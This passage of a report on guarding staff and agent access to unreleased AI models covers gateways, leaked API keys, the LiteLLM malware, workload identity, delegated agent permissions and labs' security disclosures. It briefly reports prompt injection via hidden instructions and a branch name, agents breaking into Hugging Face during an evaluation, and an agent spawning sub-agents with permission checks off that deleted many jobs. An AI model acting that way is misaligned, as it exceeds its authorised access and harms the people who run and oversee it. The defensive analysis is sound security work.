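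The paper's main example is an agent called SalesGenie, which is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a secret strategy document. Valente and Zalewski write that BeyondCorp would allow the request because the user, the agent and the machine are all valid. Beyond Zero detects that the user's work is unrelated to company strategy, so it requires the user to confirm that the request was intended and get approval from the team that owns the document. When the user fails to do so, and a slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system contains the user.

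The example makes BeyondCorp look weaker than it was. Cittadini and colleagues already left finer decisions to the application behind the proxy, and a strategy document normally has its own list of readers, so the request passes only if that list is too broad. Such lists often are too broad, and this is a better argument for the proposal, especially when an agent can search everything its user can open.

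The rule that triggers the first challenges is also fixed. It requires anyone requesting highly confidential data to have a relevant work assignment. AI helps label the data and track assignments, but the system doesn't have to guess the requester's intentions when the request arrives. The purpose condition in Heron's policy works the same way, and a lab can use it today.

Deciding on each action separately would suit models well. A lab might let 40 evaluators chat with Heron, ten of them run large batches, and two switch off its safety filters, each time with a colleague's approval. A single permission for the whole chat page can't express those differences. Behavioural reasoning could also catch what fixed rules miss, such as an evaluator who stays under every limit but spends a week collecting the kind of answers a competitor would want for distillation.

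Valente and Zalewski also suggest that the system could drop key touches when the risk seems low, such as when the same person appears at the usual time and place. That would be a mistake for unreleased models, because an intruder on an infected laptop would look like that same person. The AI assessment should be able to add checks to the fixed rules but never remove any. This also limits the damage if an attacker writes a justification that misleads the AI.

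*Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes an architecture and scenarios but gives no measured results. Adkins and Ramamoorthy report that early prototypes and deployments inside Google improved the detection of access abuse, and they promise data in later papers. Until those appear, nobody outside Google can say how many attacks the system catches or how often it blocks people doing their jobs.

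### The cost of false alarms

Even a very accurate system would interrupt people often. If it wrongly challenged 0.1% of a lab's 400,000 daily requests, it would issue 400 mistaken challenges a day. If an intruder sent 20 prompts on the same day and the system challenged 18 of them, only about 4% of the day's 418 challenges would go to the intruder.

Whether 400 is too many depends on what each one costs:

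| Response to each false alarm | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| Key touch, 5 seconds | 33 minutes across the whole company |
| Manager's approval, 30-minute wait | 200 hours of waiting |
| Review by a security analyst, 10 minutes | 67 hours, or more than eight full-time analysts |

Asking for a key touch at each alarm is clearly practical. Heron's four-hour rule, applied to all 2,000 employees, would already produce about 4,000 touches a day, so 400 more would hardly matter. Approvals and reviews are practical only if the lab reserves them for a small fraction of the alarms. The lab needs to be even more careful with containment, since locking out 1% of the employees who trigger false alarms would still stop four people's work every day.

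Some teams will also get more alarms than others. The lab's safety evaluators probably would, because someone testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack sends prompts that look like an attacker's. The lab can first run the system for a month without enforcing it, as Google does with new device rules, and count the challenges each team would get.

If agents raise traffic to four million requests a day, the same error rate produces 4,000 false alarms, many of them at night when nobody is there to touch a key. Behavioural monitoring also reduces employees' privacy. In one of the paper's scenarios, the system detects that an administrator is looking up basic questions about a service in another window. Rose and colleagues point out that records like these become a target for attackers.

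### The gateway software as a target

The gateway handles every prompt and often holds the credentials for the services behind it. In 2026 attackers targeted LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies use to manage API keys and send requests to models from many suppliers. The public reports show how a gateway can fail, though they don't link the attacks to any lab's gateway for unreleased models.

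On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both contained malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. The code was built to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the machine and send them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

The attackers got in through LiteLLM's release process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, believe that the source was Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its code and that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM hadn't locked the scanner to a specific version. The scanner ran in the same environment as everything else, so it could read the long-lived passwords for publishing new releases.

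LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI imposed the quarantine. A company that searched only the log entries from the first 40 minutes could have missed an infection. The number of downloads doesn't equal the number of victims, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

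PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components. PyPI recommends using lock files, which record a hash of every package so that changed code won't install, and waiting a few days before accepting new releases.

Waiting can leave a gateway with unpatched flaws. In March, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or move to a later release it had verified. It later disclosed a flaw in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so version 1.82.6 was free of the malware but still vulnerable. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) explains that the flaw was in the code that checks API keys. An attacker without a key could enter database commands in its place and gain access to the gateway's database. Attempts to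 exploit the flaw began about 36 hours after disclosure. A month earlier, Dholakia and Jaff had written that their investigation so far had ruled out attacks of this kind by people without credentials.

CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws under active attack on 8 May and set a deadline of 11 May for fixing it, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. In June it added a second LiteLLM flaw that let attackers run commands, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns* reports. A lab therefore needs to delay ordinary updates but be able to review and install an urgent security fix the same day.

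A lab should also plan for an attacker taking control of its gateway. The gateway needs to connect only to the policy engine, the identity provider, the log store and the model servers, so the network can block its connections to anything else. This would have stopped the March malware from sending out what it found. The gateway should hold no credentials for publishing code or administering the cloud, and it should send its logs to a machine where it can add records but not delete them. The model servers can enforce their own limit on each person's output, using the name in the policy engine's signed statement, in case the gateway stops counting.

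## Giving programs and AI agents access without lasting secrets

The policy for Heron in the previous section would block a nightly test, a notebook (a document with runnable code) left running over the weekend, or an AI agent working overnight, because nobody is there to touch a security key. The lab still needs these programs to query its models, so somebody exempts them, usually by issuing an API key. Anyone who finds a copy of that API key gets the same exemption.

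### The xAI key on GitHub

In 2025 a member of xAI's technical staff put an API key in a public GitHub repository, apparently by mistake. The key was in an .env file, where programmers keep a program's settings and passwords. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, found it on 2 March and automatically emailed the staff member.

The key still worked about two months later, when Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found it independently and posted about it on LinkedIn. GitGuardian then wrote to xAI directly on 30 April. Twelve hours later, xAI asked GitGuardian to resubmit the report through a bug bounty program. Within a few more hours, the repository was gone and the key no longer worked.

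According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned (given extra training for a particular purpose). They included an apparently unreleased model, grok-2.5V; a development model, research-grok-2p5v-1018; and grok-spacex-2024-11-04, which may have been trained on SpaceX's data. xAI did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment, so the description of these models' status relies on what GitGuardian saw.

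The key worked for about 60 days after the first alert. In that time, one stream running at 50 output tokens a second could have produced about 259 million tokens, 120 times as many as in a full 12-hour session. Neither GitGuardian nor KrebsOnSecurity reports that anyone misused the key.

A narrower key would have limited the damage. xAI lets customers restrict a key to particular models, and a script that needed only the public Grok did not need access to the other 60. The alert went only to the employee. GitGuardian spent hours looking for a way to contact the company because xAI's website had no security.txt, a standard file that lists a security contact. A lab should publish one, route alerts about its staff's code to the security team, and be able to cancel any key without its owner's help.

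xAI had a second leak in July 2025. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* reports that a software developer at the US Department of Government Efficiency uploaded xAI credentials to GitHub in a script called agent.py. That key gave access to at least 52 models, including the latest version of Grok. Training xAI's staff would not have prevented this leak, because the developer worked for the government.

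### The stolen Codex sign-ins

A program on someone's computer may use that person's sign-in instead of an API key. Codex, for example, can save its user's sign-in to a file called auth.json, which the codexui-android add-on stole in 2026.

Developers had little chance of noticing the theft, according to Eriksen's *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*. The malicious code wasn't in the add-on's source code on GitHub, only in the version on npm, the public store from which developers install JavaScript packages. Whenever the add-on started, it sent the whole file to a web address beginning with "sentry", the name of a common error-reporting service, so the traffic looked routine. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* reports that two Android apps with more than 60,000 combined downloads stole sign-ins in the same way. The add-on's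 author briefly posted that they had lost access to their npm account, then replaced the post with a statement that didn't address the findings.

The file contained both an access token and a refresh token. The refresh token matters more because a thief can keep exchanging it for new access tokens. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* explains that a refresh token can expire or be revoked, and that one machine's copy can stop working if another machine renews first. Eriksen's statement that the token "doesn't expire" is therefore too strong.

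Codex renews a sign-in older than about eight days, and a failed renewal might reveal that a thief had renewed it first. Signing in again would not have helped here, though, because the add-on sent the new tokens to the attacker the next time it started. A victim has to remove the add-on and then revoke the stolen tokens, which can keep working after the add-on is gone.

OpenAI recommends an API key for most automated jobs and discourages copying auth.json to a test server unless the job needs a person's Codex account. This is reasonable because a key for one project usually exposes less than a whole account. OpenAI's *Access tokens* describes Codex tokens made for scripts. They last from one day to indefinitely, and anyone who holds one can start Codex runs as the person who created it. All three credentials are lasting secrets unless someone sets a short expiry, so none is a good way to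 reach an unreleased model.

### How a program proves where it runs

A program can authenticate without a stored secret because the platform that starts it can confirm its identity. A cloud service has a record of which job it put on which machine, and it can sign a statement identifying the job. The program exchanges that statement for a short-lived token. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this arrangement to customers under the name workload identity federation.

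A lab can do the same for its own gateway. Suppose Alice's team tests Heron's coding every night using GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs:

1. An administrator writes a rule for the job. It names the repository, the branch, the model (Heron), the purpose (coding tests) and the responsible person (Alice).
2. At 2 a.m. GitHub starts the job and gives it a signed statement of the repository and branch it comes from. The statement expires within minutes.
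3. The job sends the statement to the lab's token service.
4. The token service checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time, and the audience, which must be this token service. It then compares the repository and branch with the rule.
5. If everything matches, the service issues a 15-minute token that works only for Heron and only for coding tests.
6. The job sends its prompts with the token. The gateway checks the token each time and logs the job, the run and Alice's name.
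7. When the token is about to expire, the job gets a new statement and repeats the exchange. It never receives a refresh token.

The job's code contains no secret to steal, even if someone publishes it on GitHub. A token that ends up in a log is useless after 15 minutes.

The lab itself has to restrict access to a single model. Anthropic's standard token gives the same access as an API key for the workspace (a customer's subdivision of its account), according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*. The lab also has to record who is responsible for the job, because these systems name a service account, which belongs to a program. If Alice leaves, the lab should pause the job until someone else takes responsibility for it.

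OpenAI's limit on a token's lifetime is a better one for a lab to copy than Anthropic's. An OpenAI token lasts at most an hour and never outlives the statement that the program exchanged for it, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*. Anthropic lets customers set a token's lifetime anywhere from one minute to 24 hours, with a default of one hour, but caps it at twice the statement's remaining life. If a statement has five minutes left, OpenAI's token lasts at most five minutes and Anthropic's at most ten.

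Notebooks and scripts that a researcher runs at a desk don't need a workload identity. The researcher can sign in with a security key and let the program use a short-lived token bound to the laptop. Anthropic's `ant auth login` command lets developers sign in interactively instead of handling an API key. If the notebook has to run all weekend, the researcher should move it to a server where it can have its own workload identity.

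### Mistakes that bring the risk back

An overly broad rule can let in the wrong program. OpenAI's guide includes a condition that accepts any branch of a repository, but adds a second that requires the main branch. Without the second condition, anyone who could create a branch could run their own code there and get a token. Even with it, anyone who can change the main branch can change what the job sends to the model, so a second person should approve those changes.

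A forgotten API key can also keep a program from using workload identity. Anthropic warns that its software silently uses a key left in a program's settings before it tries workload identity. The job keeps working, so the team may believe it has switched when it hasn't. Anthropic advises customers to set up workload identity, remove the old key everywhere, confirm which credential the program is using, and then delete the key. Codex uses workload identity if it finds both, which is safer, but an unused key still works for anyone who steals it.

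Malicious software inside a job can request tokens just as the job can. With workload identity, the compromised scanner in the LiteLLM attack would have found no long-lived password, but it might have been able to request a token. A lab should run such tools in a separate job that isn't allowed to request tokens. If the nightly test itself is infected and runs for two hours, one stream can produce 360,000 output tokens, so the job also needs its own limit.

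### Four ways to protect a program's access

| Credential | What a thief needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stored API key | A copy of the key | Works anywhere until someone cancels it |
| API key limited by network | A copy, and a way to send requests from an approved address | Many programs may share the address |
| Certificate-bound token | The token and the certificate's private key | An ordinary file can hold both |
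| Workload identity | A token that hasn't expired, or control of the job | Depends on the platform and the rule |

A network limit is quick to add and would have made the leaked xAI key useless to most people who found it. It is much weaker against an intruder who already controls another program on the same network.

Buyers should check what a supplier means by certificate support. OpenAI can require a client certificate with each API request, in addition to the usual key or token, according to its *Mutual TLS*. OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* describes another method, in which a program exchanges a certificate for a short-lived token and must then send both. But OpenAI checks the two separately and doesn't bind the token to the certificate, so a thief who has one program's token and another program's certificate may be able to use them together.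 OpenAI also doesn't check certificate revocation lists during the exchange, so a lab that uses this method should keep its certificates short-lived.

The best combination for an unreleased model is a workload identity whose token is bound to a key held by the job. The workload identity removes the need for a stored secret, and the binding stops a thief from using a copied token elsewhere in the few minutes before it expires.

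### What the labs' own APIs support

The major labs' public APIs had moved some way from stored keys by late 2026:

| API | What a program can use | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | API key or workload identity, with a client certificate as an optional extra | Token not bound to the certificate |
| OpenAI Codex | Access token, stored sign-in or workload identity | Workload identity is in beta and on request |
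| Anthropic's Claude API | API key or workload identity | Stored keys still work |
| Google's Gemini API | API key tied to a service account | Still a stored secret |
| xAI API | API key, with a client certificate for enterprise customers on request | Still a stored secret |

Anthropic made workload identity generally available for every Claude API endpoint on 17 June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Anthropic's *Authentication* still suggests API keys for prototypes and scripts. xAI's *API Reference* lists only an API key for sending prompts. These services are for customers, so they don't show how the labs' own programs reach unreleased models.

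Google's older Gemini keys identified a project but not a caller. Google's *Using Gemini API keys* explains that each newer key acts as a particular service account, and that Google can quickly block newer keys it detects in a leak. Google planned to reject the older keys from September 2026.

Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* explains that companies had put Google keys for services such as Maps in public web pages, which was normal practice, and that some of those keys could silently gain access to Gemini. The same could happen at a lab that adds a new model to an existing API, so existing keys should not work for an unreleased model until someone explicitly grants them access.

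### Agents that act for a person

An agent creates a further problem because it chooses its own steps. The easiest way to connect one is to let it use its user's session, which gives it access to everything the user can open. Valente and Zalewski call this "ambient authority". An attacker can exploit this access by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lab should therefore assume that an agent may find and use any credential it can reach.

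Delegated access gives the agent less than its user has. Each request carries the agent's own identity, the identity of the user it is working for, and the task. The gateway allows only what all three permit:

*allowed = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's permissions*

The symbol ∩ means overlap. Suppose Alice can query three unreleased models and read 300 code repositories. Her team's coding agent may query two of those models, including Heron, and read the team's 12 repositories. She asks it to fix a failing test, which requires Heron and one repository. The agent gets access to only that model and repository, for two hours. If it had inherited Alice's session, a hidden instruction could have made it read all 300 repositories.

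The system has to check the user's permissions at every request, not only when the task begins. If Alice moves to another team an hour into the task, the agent should lose access to Heron at its next request. Checking the agent's own permissions as well prevents a senior researcher from giving a poorly tested agent access to something the lab never approved it to use.

Google Cloud offers much of this to customers. Its Agent Identity service gives every agent its own identity, with a certificate that lasts 24 hours and access tokens bound to that certificate. An agent can act on its own authority or for a user, and when it acts for a user, the logs show both identities. A replacement agent gets a new identity even if it has the same name and code, so it doesn't inherit the old agent's permissions. Valente and Zalewski want an industry standard that would also attach the task to each action.

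The agent shouldn't hold the user's credentials if the lab can avoid it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* describes how researchers at BeyondTrust exploited the Codex flaw mentioned earlier. They hid commands in the name of a GitHub branch. When Codex worked on the branch, it ran the commands, which retrieved a GitHub token from Codex's container, the isolated environment it worked in. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

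In one of Google Cloud's configurations, the gateway decrypts the user's credentials without exposing them to the agent. An attacker who controls such an agent can still send requests through the gateway during the task, but has no credential to steal. Agents can also use workload identity to reach other internal systems. Anthropic offers this for Claude agents, which can present a short-lived signed token to a customer's system, which then controls what the agent may do.

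When a task needs a repository that Alice didn't expect, the agent can ask for access. She sees a page that names the repository and can approve the request with a touch of her security key. If the agent asks 50 times a day, she will start approving without reading. Frequent requests usually mean that the lab has defined the task too narrowly and should widen its permissions.

Agents can also start other agents. Each new agent should get no more than the permissions of the one that started it, and the whole group should share one output limit and one end time. Without a shared limit, an agent allowed 100,000 output tokens could start ten more and get another million. Ending the original task should stop all of them.

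## Testing the gate and judging a lab's claims

A lab can write a sound access policy and still let unauthorized people in through an old sign-in page, a forgotten test server or an overly helpful support agent. The most reliable way to find these gaps is to attack the gate. An outsider judging a lab should ask whether anyone has done this and what they found.

### Eight acceptance tests

The testers need written permission, a few invented employees with real accounts and security keys, and a decoy model that returns one fixed sentence and has the same policy as Heron. They should test the gateway that staff use every day, because a fresh copy won't contain the exceptions that people have added over the years.

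| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted request | Queries the decoy as an assigned evaluator on the right laptop | An answer, and a log entry with the person, laptop and model |
| 2. Fallback sign-in | Enters a correct password, then tries a texted code, an app code, a push prompt and email recovery | No session by any of these methods |
| 3. Unknown device | Signs in with a valid key on a newly bought laptop, then on a lab laptop that has missed a critical patch | Refusal and an alert for the new laptop, and only repair services for the unpatched one |
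| 4. Replayed session | Copies a session token to a second High-tier laptop assigned to the same person | Refusal of the first prompt from the second laptop |
| 5. Direct route | Calls the model servers from another machine in the lab's cloud | No connection, or a refusal because the request has no signed statement |
| 6. Leaver | Records an invented employee's dismissal during a long reply and a scheduled job | Both stop within a minute, and the account and its API keys no longer work |
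| 7. Help desk | Phones as an employee who has lost both keys | No reset by phone, and a warning to the real employee |
| 8. Occupied laptop | Sends prompts from an evaluator's unlocked, signed-in laptop | Answers until the next key touch or output limit, and a call from the security team |

The permitted request comes first because a gateway that is down refuses everyone, and so would pass most of the other tests. This request also tests the log, and the testers should repeat that check with a sample of real accounts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of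 jobs, which is how Anthropic found out.

For the replay test, the second laptop has to be healthy and assigned to the same person. If the tester uses a home computer, the device check will refuse the request, and the lab won't learn whether the token is bound. With DBSC, a copied cookie may work for a few minutes, so the tester should record when it stops working. The tester should also try a valid token from another internal service to check the audience limit.

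The lab can automate the replay, direct-route and leaver tests and run them after every change to the gateway. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it does something similar where appropriate, automatically testing that new infrastructure code hasn't opened a connection between two machines that shouldn't be able to communicate.

A single test call to the help desk proves little if the result depends on who answers. If agents wrongly grant one reset request in ten, five test calls will all end in refusal 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The lab would need 29 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the software blocks every reset until a second person approves it, a few calls are enough to confirm that the block works.

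The gateway can't detect an intruder who is using an authorised laptop, so the useful result of the last test is the number of output tokens the tester collected before somebody called.

### Four measures to track

Tests show how the gate behaved on one day. Between tests, the lab can track four numbers:

| Measure | What to count | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on hardware keys | Accounts that can reach an unreleased model and have no weaker method enabled | 100% |
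| Exceptions | Every open exemption from a sign-in, device or policy rule, with its age | None without an end date |
| Time to revoke | Time from the decision to remove someone until their last accepted request | Under a minute in the worst case |
| Lasting API keys | Stored keys that work for an unreleased model and stay valid for more than a day | Zero |

A lab can easily inflate the first number by counting every account with a registered key. If 1,980 of 2,000 accounts have keys, but 300 of those can still use push approval, only 84% are on hardware keys alone. The remaining accounts matter as much as the percentage, as the unprotected laptops did in the TanStack incident.

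The lab should report how long its slowest revocation took. Suppose it revokes access for 99 people in one minute each but takes ten days for the hundredth. The median is one minute and the average is about two hours and 25 minutes, but one former employee kept access for ten days.

To count long-lived API keys, the lab should search the gateway's logs as well as the official list of keys, because people often forget to register a key they created for a quick test.

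Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes plans to reduce exceptions and bypasses and to improve the metrics for resolving exceptions on time. The report doesn't include the number of exceptions.

### What the gate costs researchers

Researchers who lose too much time at the gate will look for ways around it, so the lab should measure that cost too. Youssef (2025), in *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation*, proposes a single score for the trade-off. It combines sign-in time (*L*), failure rate (*F*), prompts (*P*), help-desk tickets (*H*) and remaining risk (*R*), each scaled from 0 to 1. A higher score is supposed to be worse. With equal weights, the formula is:

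SFQ = 0.2 × (*L* + *F* + *P* + *H* + (1 − *R*))

The risk term in the score is reversed. Lower scores are better, and Youssef states that lower risk reduces the score, but a control that only cuts the remaining risk from 0.5 to 0.1 raises it by 0.08. This helps explain why password-only sign-in gets the best score in the paper, 0.326, and all the controls combined get the worst, 0.538.

The validation is also too weak for a lab to use this score to choose its controls. The policy comparison is a simulation, and its figures for how well each control works come partly from expert estimates. The field data come from an unnamed passkey deployment with 1,200 users, 12 weeks of observation and a baseline of 12.8 help-desk tickets per 100 users a week. All three numbers are also settings in the simulation. Youssef reports no account takeovers in the deployment but has no comparison group.

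It is simpler to add up the hours. For a lab with 2,000 employees and Heron's rules, a day might look like this:

| Source of delay | Assumption | Time lost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Key touches | 4,000 touches, 5 seconds each | 5.6 hours |
| Laptops that drop out of the High tier | 20 laptops, 30 minutes each | 10 hours |
| Requests to use another model | 20 requests, 4 hours' wait each | 80 hours |

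The assumptions are invented, and people can do other work while they wait. Even so, a lab that wants to make the gate less annoying should probably speed up approvals before removing any key touches.

Too many prompts also make people careless. Anthropic found that when employees reviewed commands written by its coding tool, Claude Code, even simple attempts to make a command look relevant appeared likely to fool them. Anthropic thought this was probably because almost none of the commands were malicious. Most users also automatically approved code changes and simple commands. A lab should therefore save step-up checks for actions that people can judge.

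Anthropic has gone further in measuring the burden. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, by October 2026 it had built prototype research environments with extreme security practices and run workloads in them to test how much the practices reduced productivity. It didn't publish the results in the roadmap. In May it had been sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to deploy isolated inference systems soon.

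### What published standards cover

NIST SP 800-63B-4, a 2025 sign-in guideline, isn't limited to any kind of service, so a lab can apply it directly to an internal chat page. It defines three assurance levels. The middle level requires two factors, accepts synced passkeys, and requires the service to offer a phishing-resistant option. The highest level requires phishing-resistant sign-in with a private key that can't be exported, and a new sign-in at least every 12 hours. This is the level to ask for to protect access to an unreleased model. But the guideline covers how users prove their identity and includes little about the laptop, so a sign-in from an unpatched home computer can still comply.

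RAND's security levels concern the weights. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five levels by the kind of attacker that a lab can probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professionals looking for easy targets
- **SL3:** cybercrime groups and insiders
- **SL4:** standard operations by the most capable state hacking organisations
- **SL5:** those organisations' top-priority operations

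Good protection for weights often includes strong sign-in and managed laptops, which also protect the chat page if the lab applies them there. But a lab could in principle protect its weights to SL4 and still let someone query the model with an API key stolen from a contractor.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, comes closer to covering query access. Besides the registry of weights described earlier, its security measures include multi-factor authentication, limits on sharing accounts and devices, and zero trust. Under the code, a lab should also authorise only the people and programs that need software interfaces to unreleased weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and audit the list at least every six months. It should harden those interfaces too, for example by limiting the rate of output.

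An inference gateway is arguably an interface of this kind, since a model's answers depend on its weights. But these measures are meant to stop the weights from leaking. A lab could comply with them and still use texted codes as the second factor, and an output limit that prevents the theft of weights may be far too high to stop distillation.

| Standard | Identity | Device | Query access to unreleased models |
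|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | Phishing-resistant, non-exportable key at the highest level | Mostly outside its scope | Covered if the lab chooses to apply it |
| RAND's levels | Stricter with each level, for access to weights | Stricter with each level, for access to weights | Protected only indirectly |
| EU code | Multi-factor authentication, without a requirement that it resist phishing | Controls on devices that hold weights, and regular updates | Partly covered, through interfaces to weights |

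A lab can therefore truthfully claim to meet a demanding standard for weights without having shown much about who can query its models.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has published the most about its internal controls. Its 2025 report on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for its more dangerous models, lists single sign-on, multi-factor authentication with hardware keys, session timeouts, role-based permissions and access decisions that depend on context. These were among more than 100 new controls in a programme that focused on protecting model weights.

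Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 has to stop. The term is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, covering anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. All other insiders are "basic", including an evaluator who can only use the chat page, and ASL-3 is meant to stop them from stealing weights. The definition doesn't address an evaluator who misuses the chat page itself.

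Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It explained that the main danger was many people using a model without safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal weights didn't change the risk much. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it doesn't apply to keeping an unreleased model secret, because a single employee can break that secrecy. Anthropic did promise in its ASL-3 announcement to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

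The exclusion still applied in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls, half of which bear directly on the gate:

| Control | Scope that Anthropic gives |
|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | Authentication, with no stated limit |
| Approved, managed devices only | Systems containing model weights |
| New sign-in every hour | Privileged cloud identities |
| Refusal of stolen credentials used from other networks | Sensitive resources |
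| Approval by a second employee | Model weights and other sensitive resources |

The device rule might cover the chat page, because the servers that answer prompts contain the weights. But employees sign in to a gateway in front of those servers, and Anthropic doesn't explain whether the rule applies to the gateway. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic listed the same ten controls in August but redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

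Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further. Once AI can automate AI research, they call for security roughly at RAND's SL4 and for limits on what any insider, including the chief executive, can do with internal tools. These recommendations address query access, since internal tools may have fewer restrictions than public ones. But Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

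Two smaller disclosures concern the gate more directly. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) still lists a non-binding plan from October 2024 to restrict devices that fall behind on critical updates until they are patched. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it was building controls on internal inference to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

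In its 2024 post on research infrastructure, OpenAI describes AccessManager, an internal service that sends requests for sensitive resources, including weights, to designated approvers. It can require more than one approval and make access expire. This is a sensible design for per-model permissions, but OpenAI doesn't explain there whether staff need such a permission to chat with an unreleased model. OpenAI's passkey rule, described earlier, applies to outside security researchers.

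Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels for the weights of models that reach certain capabilities, with the highest levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Google's BeyondCorp papers explain employee access in more detail than anything from Anthropic or OpenAI. But they cover company applications in general, and most predate Google's current AI models, so they don't show which rules apply to an unreleased Gemini model.

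Anthropic's openness can make it look worse than companies that publish less. The Next Web observed in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Zvi gave Anthropic credit for revealing failures it didn't have to disclose, but objected that the company still used only ASL-3 precautions for Model 2. Zvi thought the theft of that model would be extremely bad and that state attackers should not be out of scope.

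### The dispute over Anthropic's compliance

The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's weights can only be as secure as the cloud companies that run them. Anthropic had promised to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. But executives and data-centre staff at a cloud company might be able to access the weights, and some of these companies compete with Anthropic.

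Someone replying from Anthropic's side said the company did seem highly protected against the groups it had listed, including employees of partner companies who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. They stressed that this was an impression and that they didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. They added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident.

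The critic remained doubtful and thought hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive. The answer depends on who has authorised access at each cloud company and how well the partners' controls work, and neither is public. Anthropic requires its partners to use multi-factor authentication, audit logs and protections against insiders. This requirement supports Anthropic's reply, but it isn't evidence that the controls work.

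The dispute shows that a gate on query access doesn't stop someone at a cloud company who can copy the weights, because that person can run the model without going through the gateway.

Critics also doubt how firm the commitments are. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, and that version 3.0 moved away from commitments of that kind. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense of the change written in a personal capacity, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. That is true, so outsiders should check the latest version before relying on any promise. The goals in the safety roadmap are weaker still, since Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

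### What outsiders can't establish

Outsiders cannot tell from public documents how many people can query a given unreleased model, whether all of them need a hardware key, how many exceptions exist, how quickly departing employees lose access, or whether another route bypasses the gateway.

A lab may not know all of this either. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's February report did not list its human feedback platforms as a source of risk, although they were running without biological filters at the time. Anthropic later concluded that other such gaps were more likely than it had thought.

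Certificates reduce the uncertainty only a little. Anthropic holds SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two common security attestations, and auditors had to examine its controls for both. But the certificates don't show whether an auditor tried to sign in to an unreleased model's page with a code sent by text message.

Independent testing gives better evidence. A staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it hadn't done so for the August report.

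A lab could let an outside tester run the eight tests, and then publish the date, the tester's name, the results and the four measures. It could wait to publish until it had fixed any failures, so that the results didn't help an attacker. METR's free template for labs' safety and security frameworks (2025) has a heading for the effectiveness of mitigations, where these figures would fit.
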